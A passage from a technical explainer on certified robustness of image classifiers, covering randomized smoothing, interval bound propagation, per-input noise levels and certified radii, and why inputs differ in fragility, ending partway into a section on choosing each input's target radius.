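# Adapting certified robustness to each input: why inputs differ in fragility, and when per-example radii help

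## What a robustness certificate guarantees and what can vary between inputs

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's answer at one particular input stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Research on such certificates began because modern image classifiers, though accurate on ordinary pictures, often give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers discovered this weakness in 2013 and have since worked both on making classifiers harder to mislead and on proving that they have succeeded.

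Most work on certified robustness uses the same setting for every input, such as the size of change to train against, the amount of noise or the computing budget. But inputs differ widely in how much change they tolerate. A classifier may keep its label for a sharp photograph of a truck under a change that would make it relabel a blurred cat as a dog. Adaptive methods therefore give each input its own setting, aiming to gain robustness where that is easy without losing accuracy where it is hard. Whether the robustness proof still holds depends on which setting varies.

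### Perturbations, attacks and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the classifier mislabels x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker can make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

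Recent commercial systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models that read images with subtly altered images, using basic techniques more than a decade old.

The usual way to test a defence is to attack it, but one attack's failure doesn't show that others would fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvents thirteen published defences, although their inventors had already tried attacks tailored to them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Even on a small network, a thorough attack can miss a perturbation that works. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably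 Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a standard attack could not get misclassified in 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a change that made the network label the image "two". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a strong defence should withstand future attacks within the stated budget as well as existing ones, which no finite list of failed attacks can establish.

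*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines the robust radius of an input as the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, or zero if the classifier already mislabels the input. The certified radius is a proved lower bound on that distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, as *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains. For example, a successful attack at distance 0.8 shows that the robust radius is at most 0.8, and a certificate of 0.5 shows that it is at least 0.5. Deciding exactly whether the robust radius exceeds a given distance is NP-complete for common networks. All known exact methods therefore become impractically slow as networks grow, so for large networks one settles for a lower bound. A small certified radius may mean that the input is fragile or only that the proof is weak, and this ambiguity carries over to any system that adapts to certified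 radii.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier on top of an ordinary network, called the base classifier. This smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often for copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added. The noise level σ, which is the standard deviation of that noise, is the same for every input in the standard method. Cohen and colleagues certify an input x as follows.

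1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x, usually 100, run them through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set, typically n = 100,000, and count how many copies receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the candidate label. The failure probability α, usually 0.001, limits the chance that p is too high.
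4. If p exceeds 1/2, report the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), measured in the ℓ2 norm. Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The second step needs fresh samples because the first set were used to choose the label and are therefore biased towards it. For the third step, most implementations use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is roughly the smallest probability compatible with the observed count.

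Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat". The lower bound p is about 0.99, so R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can then change the smoothed classifier's answer, and the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate for this input is at most one in a thousand. Using the lower bound instead of the raw share of votes, 0.991, reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16.

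Moving from x to x + δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two noise distributions overlap so much that a label that dominates around x cannot disappear around x + δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers that give the label with probability p around x, the label's share falls most at x + δ when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In that worst case the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. In the example, the label's share is at least 91% at distance 0.5 and 63% at distance 1.0. This lower bound reaches 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

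The argument uses no information about the network except p, so smoothing works with base classifiers of any size and design. No proof based on the same information can give a larger ℓ2 radius. But the argument assumes that the classifier uses the same σ at x and at x + δ.

### The ceiling on the radius, and the choice of σ

The certified radius is limited even when all n samples get the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, the chance of all n samples agreeing on it would be pⁿ. The confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, so p = α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81. No input can therefore receive a radius above about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere and its true robust radius is infinite.

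More samples raise this ceiling very slowly. A million samples take ten times the computation and raise it only to about 4.35σ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 samples on the image collection CIFAR-10, which lowers the ceiling to about 3.2σ. Certification is already slow with 100,000 samples. It took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

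The practical way to certify large radii is therefore to raise σ, but this also lowers accuracy. Strong noise hides the details that distinguish classes, so the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisy copies, and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on clean images. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues show both effects. Each percentage below is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the value in the column heading. The ceilings follow from the formula above.

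| σ | Ceiling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

At noise level σ = 0.12, the classifier is right on 83% of clean images but can certify none of them at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00, it certifies 14% at radius 1.5 but misclassifies more than half of the clean images. Base classifiers have improved since 2019, many by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying. But Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still find no single noise level that performs well at both small and large radii.

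The same trade-off applies to single images, and the best σ depends on the image. More noise can help an image far from any other class. At σ = 0.25 every noisy copy may receive the right label, which gives the ceiling radius of 0.95, while at σ = 0.5 a bound of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16. For an image near a class boundary, the bound might be 0.9 at σ = 0.25 and only 0.55 at σ = 0.5, and its radius would shrink from 0.32 to 0.06. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) conclude that a single global σ is suboptimal, because inputs close to the boundary need little noise and inputs far from it need more.

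### Interval bound propagation and training at one ε

Unlike smoothing, which uses only the network's votes, interval bound propagation (IBP) uses the network's internal computations and involves no sampling. It replaces each input value with the interval of values that the attacker could produce, then computes, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's output. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, the attacker cannot change the answer.

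A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the method. Let the score for label A be ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the score for label B be ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and the network answers A. Now allow an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.05:

- x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25.
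- The score for A lies between 0.70 and 0.90.
- The score for B lies between 0.30 and 0.50.

Since 0.70 exceeds 0.50, the answer A is certain. At ε = 0.15 the intervals widen to 0.50–1.10 and 0.10–0.70, which overlap, so IBP cannot certify the answer. The network is still robust at this budget. The attacker must lower both inputs to bring A down to 0.50 but raise x₁ to bring B up to 0.70, and cannot do both at once. IBP misses this because it treats the two intervals as independent. It certifies this input for every ε below 0.1, while the true robust radius is 0.2.

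The looseness matters less if training takes it into account. Certified training computes such worst-case bounds during training and adjusts the network until they improve. Gowal and colleagues do this by building a pessimistic set of scores for each training example, with the correct label at its lower bound and all other labels at their upper bounds. They then minimize

L = κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the pessimistic scores),

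where κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns the plain task, and falls to 1/2. The budget ε meanwhile rises from 0 to a target. Since the bounds cost about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, the method scales better than tighter but slower ones, and the trained network adapts so that the crude intervals become fairly tight. In 2018 this cut the share of CIFAR-10 test images without a proof of a correct, stable answer from 78% to 68% at ε = 8/255.

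At any moment in this schedule, all training examples share the same ε, which is still common practice. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, the certified training run raises a single ε to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, attribute much of the accuracy that certified training loses on clean images to the shared ε. A network trained to be robust over a large interval around every example, including examples close to another class, becomes too rigid to separate the classes well.

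### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. This measure requires the label to be correct because a certificate proves only that the label is stable, and a wrong label can be stable too. Studies of IBP-based training usually report both accuracies. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), for example, reports clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the budget under test.

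The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrongly classified inputs counting as zero. For example, if a classifier labels three of four test images correctly, with certified radii of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the fourth wrongly, its clean accuracy is 75%, its certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0, and its ACR is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy plotted against radius. It can rise because a few robust inputs become more robust while fragile ones gain nothing. Published ACRs are not always comparable. Nurlanov and colleagues divide theirs by the largest radius they allow, so their ACR is a percentage of that limit, and they use ℓ∞ radii, which can't be compared with the ℓ2 radii of smoothing.

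For smoothed classifiers, certified accuracy is an estimate. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as ten. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this and find that its effect is negligible.

### Soundness, and the four things that can vary

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verification method as sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. IBP is sound but incomplete, as the two-neuron network showed. A certificate is sound only if it is true of the deployed classifier. If that classifier is adaptive, this includes any rule it uses to pick a noise level for each input. For methods that rely on random samples, the certificate must be true with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the failure probability.

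Deployment can invalidate a proof even without adaptation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits rounding errors. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.8. Their repair adds almost no overhead for images, and on the ordinary classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates hardly differed from the usual ones. The danger therefore comes mainly from someone who sets out to obtain false certificates. Szász and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that bound a network's outputs, where the verifier can miss a hidden behaviour that only the deployment hardware triggers.

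Adapting to each input adds risks, and their size depends on which quantity varies: the reported radius, the radius required in training, the noise level or the amount of computation.

The reported radius always varies between inputs, even when every setting is the same. At σ = 0.5, an input with p = 0.6 receives a radius of 0.13, one with p = 0.9 receives 0.64, and one with p = 0.999 receives 1.55. These differences reflect the inputs and don't affect soundness, because the theorem applies to each input separately. They also don't show that a system adapts to its inputs. The certified training run in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses one ε for all examples but still yields a separate radius for each, which is the largest value on a grid up to 16/255 at which the proof succeeds.

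Using a separate training radius for each example changes only the weights of the finished network. Certification happens after training and uses those weights, however they were produced. A poor choice of training radii can reduce accuracy or shrink the certified radii, but it cannot make a correctly computed certificate false.

The noise level is different because it is part of the classifier. Suppose a rule selects σ = 0.5 at x and σ = 0.25 at a nearby point x + δ. The formula at x bounds the vote at x + δ under noise of 0.5, but the deployed classifier uses noise of 0.25 there, so the bound does not cover its vote. Súkeník and colleagues showed that, for this reason, the certificates issued by several early methods with input-dependent noise were unjustified. Sun and colleagues prove that the formula remains valid wherever σ is constant throughout the certified ball.

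A deterministic verifier can safely spend more time on some inputs than on others, because extra time can only turn "not proved" into "proved". When a certificate relies on random samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the sample size n was fixed in advance. Someone who keeps sampling and stops as soon as the count looks favourable has many chances to get a lucky result, which raises the true failure probability above α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once and so permit early stopping. If a system saves computation by sending easy inputs to a smaller network, its certificate must also cover the choice of network, since a perturbation might change that choice, just as it might change the noise level in a system that varies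 the noise.

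## Measuring how fragile each input is, and why inputs differ

An adaptive method needs a way to find fragile inputs before it can treat them differently. The natural measure of fragility is the robust radius, which an attack bounds from above and a certificate bounds from below.

### Bounding the robust radius of one input

Most robustness tests fix a perturbation budget and record only whether an attack succeeds within it. Suppose that one network resists every change just short of the budget, while another gives way to the slightest change. Both score 0% at that budget, as Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They therefore search for the smallest change that works. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) approach the same distance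 from below, with a verifier that looks for either a proof of robustness at a given radius or a counterexample. The two methods combine into one procedure for an input x:

1. Check that the classifier labels x correctly. If it does not, the robust radius is zero by definition.
2. Run an attack that changes x in small steps, and stop it as soon as the label changes. Record the distance from x.
3. Repeat with a different kind of attack and keep the smaller distance, u.
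4. Run the verifier at a radius in the middle of a grid. After a proof, try a larger radius; after a counterexample, try a smaller one. Stop when no untested radius remains between the largest proved radius, l, and the smallest radius with a counterexample, or when time runs out.
5. Report both l and u, with the norm and the time limit. The robust radius lies between them.

Siedel and colleagues found that several attacks in a popular software toolbox continue to the full budget after the label has changed, so the distance they return depends more on the budget than on the input. The early stop in step 2 prevents this. Siedel and colleagues also compute a lower figure, the CLEVER score, which estimates from random samples how steeply the network's outputs can change. It carries no guarantee, so it cannot replace step 4.

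Step 4 can use a binary search because a proof at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius also lies within all larger ones. The search still takes a lot of computation. Bosman and colleagues used small networks for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Running two radii at a time, they needed about 12 verifier runs and three and a half hours of processor time per image.

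For a smoothed classifier, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) gives the lower bound. A counterexample for the base classifier limits only that classifier's radius, so the attack must target the smoothed classifier, at the same σ and in the same norm.

Other measures take less computation, but their quality depends on the network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) tests the logit margin, which is the difference between a network's two highest scores, as a stand-in for distance. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between margin and distance runs from 0.28 to 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A margin threshold that catches 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flags 18% of the other images on the best of these networks and 83% on the worst. Anyone using the margin should therefore first compare it with attack distances on the same network.

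Distance from the boundary is the relevant measure of fragility here, because a certificate covers every attack within a distance. Another measure is the number of steps an attack needs, but this reflects the effort of only one particular attack. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) finds that CIFAR-10 images at similar distances from the boundary can need quite different numbers of steps, and concludes that distance alone does not describe vulnerability.

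### When a loose certificate looks like fragility

A one-dimensional example shows that a certified radius can be about half the true robust radius. Suppose an input is a single number, and the base classifier outputs A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At the input 0 with σ = 1, 68% of noisy copies fall between −1 and 1, so the certified radius is 0.48, even with unlimited samples. The smoothed classifier still outputs A up to a distance of 0.93. The certified radius is smaller because it must hold for every base classifier that outputs A on 68% of noisy copies, including one whose boundary lies 0.48 away. A good attack on the smoothed classifier would reveal the gap by returning a distance just above 0.93.

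Verifiers that use a network's internal computations have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) isolates it by constructing networks and inputs whose robustness is proved mathematically, with settings that make the proof gradually harder to find. If a verifier fails on such an input, the failure must come from the verifier. Networks trained with one verification method in mind can also do badly under another, which Sidibomma and Samavi call verification-specific behaviour in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026).

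Bosman and colleagues compared two versions of the same small MNIST network. The average gap between the largest proved radius and the smallest counterexample was 0.006 for the version trained on computed bounds and 0.037 for the version trained against attacks. For 98% of the images, at least one verifier run on the attack-trained version at a radius within this gap ended without an answer. On a network for German traffic signs, training against attacks widened the average gap from 0.010 to almost 0.03. Training that makes a network more robust can thus also make its robustness harder to prove, in which case certified radii alone would understate the improvement.

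More computation narrows the range from both sides but isn't guaranteed to close it. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks give tighter upper bounds but usually take more computation. For verification, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a family of networks on which an exact verifier may need exponential time.

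In practice, only a small attack distance proves that an input is fragile. Certified radii also may not rank inputs correctly by fragility. If one image's robust radius is between 0.01 and 0.03 and another's is between 0.02 and 0.04, we can't tell which image is more fragile, even though the second image's certified radius is twice the first's.

### How widely inputs differ

Bosman and colleagues applied their search to 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Verifier runs that ended without an answer affected only 2.6% of their results, so these distances are close to exact. On 11 of the 12 networks, the distances fit a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a long tail is much larger. On the network with the highest median, 7% of the correctly classified training images failed at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012,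 while 66% withstood a radius more than three times as large, 0.04.

A single budget hides this spread, and the choice of budget can change which of two networks looks more robust. At a budget of 0.012, a second network in the same study kept its answer on all of its images, while the first did so on 93%. At 0.04, the second network kept its answer on only 49%, compared with 66% for the first.

Certified radii vary just as much when every image receives the same noise. Sun and colleagues report the certified accuracy of a pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier that removes noise with a diffusion model. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the distribution of its radii:

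| Certified radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or no answer | 13% | 52% |
| Below 0.5 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.75 to 1.0 | 35% | 6% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 0% | 14% |
| 2.0 or more | 0% | 5% |

The 35% of images in the fourth row at σ = 0.25 all have radii between 0.75 and 0.80 because 10,000 samples limit the radius to 3.2σ. This limit hides differences in their robustness. The differences appear at σ = 1.0, where the limit is higher, but the classifier then fails on more than half of the images.

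For each image in the CIFAR-10 test set, Sun and colleagues also searched for the noise level σ that gives the largest certified radius with the base model held fixed. This best σ varies substantially from image to image, and their curves of radius against σ for five images peak at different values of σ. The distribution of best σ values is usually skewed. When they train a selector to predict the best σ, they give more weight to images whose best σ is rare.

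The interval example shows why such curves have a peak. With little noise, nearly every copy of the input 0 gets the answer A, and the ceiling for 100,000 samples keeps the radius near 3.8σ, so the radius grows with σ. Once a noticeable share of copies falls outside the interval, the falling vote lowers the radius more than the larger σ raises it. The radius peaks at 0.91, when σ is about 0.3. Doubling the interval's width doubles both the best σ and the peak radius.

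The best σ for an image therefore depends on the base classifier, which determines how much room there is around the image, and on the sample size, which limits the radius that can be certified. With unlimited samples, the smallest σ would be best in the interval example. But real networks need some noise, because they have small pockets of wrong answers close to many images that must be outvoted.

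### Closeness to another class

Part of the variation has a cause that no training method can remove. Let x and x′ be two inputs from different classes, both of which a classifier labels correctly, and let r(x) and r(x′) be their robust radii. A point within both radii would need two different labels at once, so the two balls cannot overlap, and

r(x) + r(x′) ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

At least one of the two inputs therefore has a robust radius of at most half the distance between them. This limit depends on the data and not on the choice of classifier, since it holds for every classifier that classifies both inputs correctly.

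*Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (2020) uses this kind of distance to compare image datasets. It finds that images in MNIST lie farther from their nearest neighbours in other classes than images in CIFAR-10 do, which fits the observation that successful attacks on MNIST tend to be visible. Because the comparison is between whole datasets, it does not show that the images with the closest neighbours within a dataset are the most fragile.

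The limit is also far larger than the distances attackers need against ordinary networks. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so two different digits almost always differ by close to the full range at some pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the inequality would allow both digits a robust radius near 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. But one of the networks Bosman and colleagues tested fails on about half of its images at a radius of 0.04. That is less than a tenth of the radius the data permit, so most of the shortfall must come from the model.

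### Atypical, mislabelled and isolated examples

The same inequality explains why unusual training examples can be fragile. Suppose a training photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog" and is surrounded by very similar cats. A network that memorises this photograph has to create a small "dog" region among the cats, and the distance to the nearest cat limits the region's size. The mislabelled photograph is then fragile, and so are the correctly labelled cats next to it, because their nearest boundary is now the edge of that region. Similarly, a correctly labelled but atypical cat that looks more like dogs than like other cats creates a small "cat" region among the dogs.

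An isolated image, with no close neighbours from any class, can have a large radius under the inequality, but no training examples determine whether the boundary runs close to it or far away. One would therefore expect robust radii in sparse regions of the data to be unpredictable, varying between networks for the same image, but not necessarily small.

A result from Bosman and colleagues fits this expectation, though it does not test it directly. Different networks agreed more about which training images were fragile than about which test images were. All the networks learned from the same training images, so those images constrain every network's boundary in the same places, while the test images constrain none of them. The overall distributions of distances did not differ significantly between training and test images.

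We cannot tell from this reasoning how many fragile images in a real dataset are mislabelled, atypical or isolated. We also cannot tell whether a classifier should be robust on them, since robustly predicting a wrong label has no benefit.

### The class an input belongs to

Classes differ in robustness even when a network classifies all of them about equally well. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured provable distances for 100 training and 100 test images of each MNIST digit on three networks. Within a network, the distributions of these distances usually differed significantly between digits. For images of a nine, the distance an attacker needed also depended on which wrong digit the attacker wanted the network to output.

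A digit's fragility depends on the network as well as on its class. The distances for twos and for sixes differed significantly among the three networks, and the sixes that were easiest to change on one network were often not the easiest on another. Class is thus a rough guide to how fragile an image is relative to others, and a rule that assigns one radius or noise level to a whole class would need to be reset for each network.

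### Architecture, training and chance

Comparing how different models rank the same inputs by fragility helps separate the influence of the data from that of the model. The more fragility depends on the data rather than the model, the more closely the rankings should match. Bosman, Berger and colleagues computed the Spearman rank correlation for every pair of their 12 MNIST networks, using the images that both networks classified correctly.

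| | Average | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test images | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Some of the fragility comes from the data, since every pair of networks agrees to some degree. But a correlation of 0.39 means that one network's ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in another's. The bounds on these networks were tight, so loose proofs cannot explain much of the disagreement. Networks with similar designs tended to agree more. The pair with the correlation of 0.82 has the same six-layer design, with 100 neurons per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The 12 networks also vary in test accuracy, from 76% to 99.6%, and equally accurate networks might agree more closely.

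Older work on other kinds of attack also found mixed agreement between networks. In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021), almost any attack produced effective adversarial versions of some images, while other images were vulnerable only on a particular network. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports much higher agreement. When computer-generated texture patterns are added to photographs, each photograph's average sensitivity correlates at 0.79 or more across networks of the Inception family. These networks are similar, and an average over many patterns is probably more stable than the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Models may therefore largely agree on which images are generally fragile and still disagree on where the nearest boundary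 lies.

Even retraining the same design changes the result. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. All ten reached about 99.4% accuracy. For each network, Le and Cao counted how many of 100 test images a leading verifier could prove robust within five minutes per image.

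| ε | Average share proved | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

These differences are much larger than the 0.06-point standard deviation in accuracy, and Le and Cao point out that they exceed the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. But using a fixed ε magnifies them. The average share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to ε, so a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the distances, or about 15%. Some of the variation may also reflect how easily the verifier could handle each network, since an image counts as not robust if the verifier finds no proof within five minutes.

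When Le and Cao split the MNIST images into two halves, the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. Randomness in training therefore seems to raise or lower the distances of most images together. On a second task, recognising frost in photographs of Mars, the correlation was weak.

The particular changes that fool a network are even more closely tied to it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attacked networks for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, then tried the successful changes on four copies retrained from other seeds. A large share of the small changes did not fool the copies, which shows that the weak directions around an image come largely from the individual network. The images may still be fragile on the copies, because a different change of the same size might succeed.

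Deliberate changes to training have a stronger effect than chance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues retrained several networks on attacked images and found larger distances in almost all cases. The gain extended over the whole set of images, not just the most fragile ones. Some per-example radii computed with one network are likely to be out of date when used to train another, because their scale can change with the training method and their order with the architecture.

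### How smoothing shrinks class regions

Randomized smoothing also makes inputs differ in fragility, because the noise moves the boundaries that determine each input's radius. In the interval example, the base classifier predicts A up to a distance of 1 on either side of 0. The smoothed classifier predicts A up to a distance of 1.00 at σ = 0.5, 0.93 at σ = 1 and 0.74 at σ = 1.25. At σ = 1.5, fewer than half of the noisy copies of the input 0 stay inside the interval, so the smoothed classifier no longer predicts A anywhere. As the region shrinks, inputs near its edge lose their correct label first, while those in the middle keep it for longer but with a smaller margin.

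The cause is the shape of the region. At a point on a flat boundary, half of the noise falls on either side, so smoothing leaves the boundary where it is. At the edge of a bounded region, noise can also push the input past the far side, so the class loses the vote. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that bounded regions shrink and eventually vanish as σ grows. Regions that are open on one side but narrow, such as a wedge, can shrink as well. With more than two classes, a class can win with less than half of the votes, so Mohapatra and colleagues count a point as part of the region if the class receives at least 1/c of the votes, where c is the number of classes. This overstates what is left of the region, so the real loss is at least as large as the loss they measure.

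High dimension makes the effect much stronger. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so smoothing removes even the centre of a ball-shaped region once σ√d exceeds the ball's radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55 and a ball of radius 10 would vanish at about σ = 0.18. At σ = 1, the typical noise is as long as the greatest possible distance between two valid images. A class can keep its region under such noise only if the region extends far beyond the set of valid images, and a class whose region is open in many directions takes over space that neighbouring classes lose.

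The accuracies of individual classes fit this account. On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found that a classifier smoothed at σ = 0.12 correctly classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1, it correctly classified only 22% of cats but still 68% of ships. In both cases, the base network had trained on images with the same amount of noise as was used for smoothing. Their averages over a wider range of noise levels, which differ slightly from these single-class figures, show how the disparity develops.

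| σ | Weakest class | Strongest class | Average certified radius | Mean radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 10% | 61% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

The gap between the weakest and the strongest class doubles from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 points at σ = 1. The average certified radius barely reflects this. It is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, although the weakest class loses half its remaining accuracy over that range. The last column improves throughout because it leaves out every image that the classifier does not classify correctly.

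Some of the disparity exists even without smoothing. Mohapatra and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without any noise and found that it was right on 78% of its weakest class and 96% of its strongest, a gap of 18 points. To see what smoothing does without noisy training, they then smoothed this network. At σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to zero on at least eight of the ten classes but reached 98% on one, because the smoothed classifier gave that label to images of nearly every class. This is an extreme case of shrinking regions, but it also reflects the network's lack of training on noisy images, so it overstates the loss for a network trained with noise.

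Training on noisy images does not always repair the damage, and a few atypical examples can make it worse. Mohapatra and colleagues construct a data set in which each input is a single number. All examples of one class lie at 0. Most examples of the other class lie a short distance to the left, but a small group lies far to the right. With enough noise, the training examples blur together, and the distant group pulls the second class's region to the right. The best possible classifier for the noisy data then misclassifies the second class's main group. The gap between the class accuracies approaches 100 points as the distant group becomes smaller, provided it is also far enough away. If all the data lie between 0 and 1, the effect begins at a σ of about 0.7, which is within the range used in practice. Nobody has shown that cats in CIFAR-10 have this geometry, so the example gives only a possible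 explanation for their low accuracy.

Súkeník and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show how varying the noise level could improve on a constant one. Their data form a disc divided between two classes like a pie, with one class confined to a very thin slice. Smoothing with a constant σ of 0.6 shrinks that class's decision region near the tip of the slice, so the classifier mislabels points there. With less noise near the boundary and more noise far from it, at the same average σ, the classifier labels some of these points correctly and also certifies larger radii for points far from the boundary.

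## Deciding how much robustness each input should have

A designer who gives each input its own radius needs a target, and the distance a network currently tolerates may be a poor one. A one-dimensional example shows why there is no single answer to what an input's radius should be. Suppose each input is one number and only four inputs occur, all equally often: 0 with label A, 0.2 with label B, 2 with label B and 4 with label A. The classes are 0.2 apart on the left and 2 apart on the right.

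Suppose a designer requires a radius of 0.5 everywhere. The inputs 0 and 0.2 have different labels, so a classifier that labels both correctly must change its output between them and is robust at neither. A classifier that labels all four inputs correctly is therefore robust at no more than two of them. A classifier that outputs B for every number below 3 and A above it is wrong at 0 but correct and robust at the other three. Its accuracy at radius 0.5 is 75%, compared with at most 50% for the classifier with no errors, so training for this radius favours the classifier that mislabels 0.

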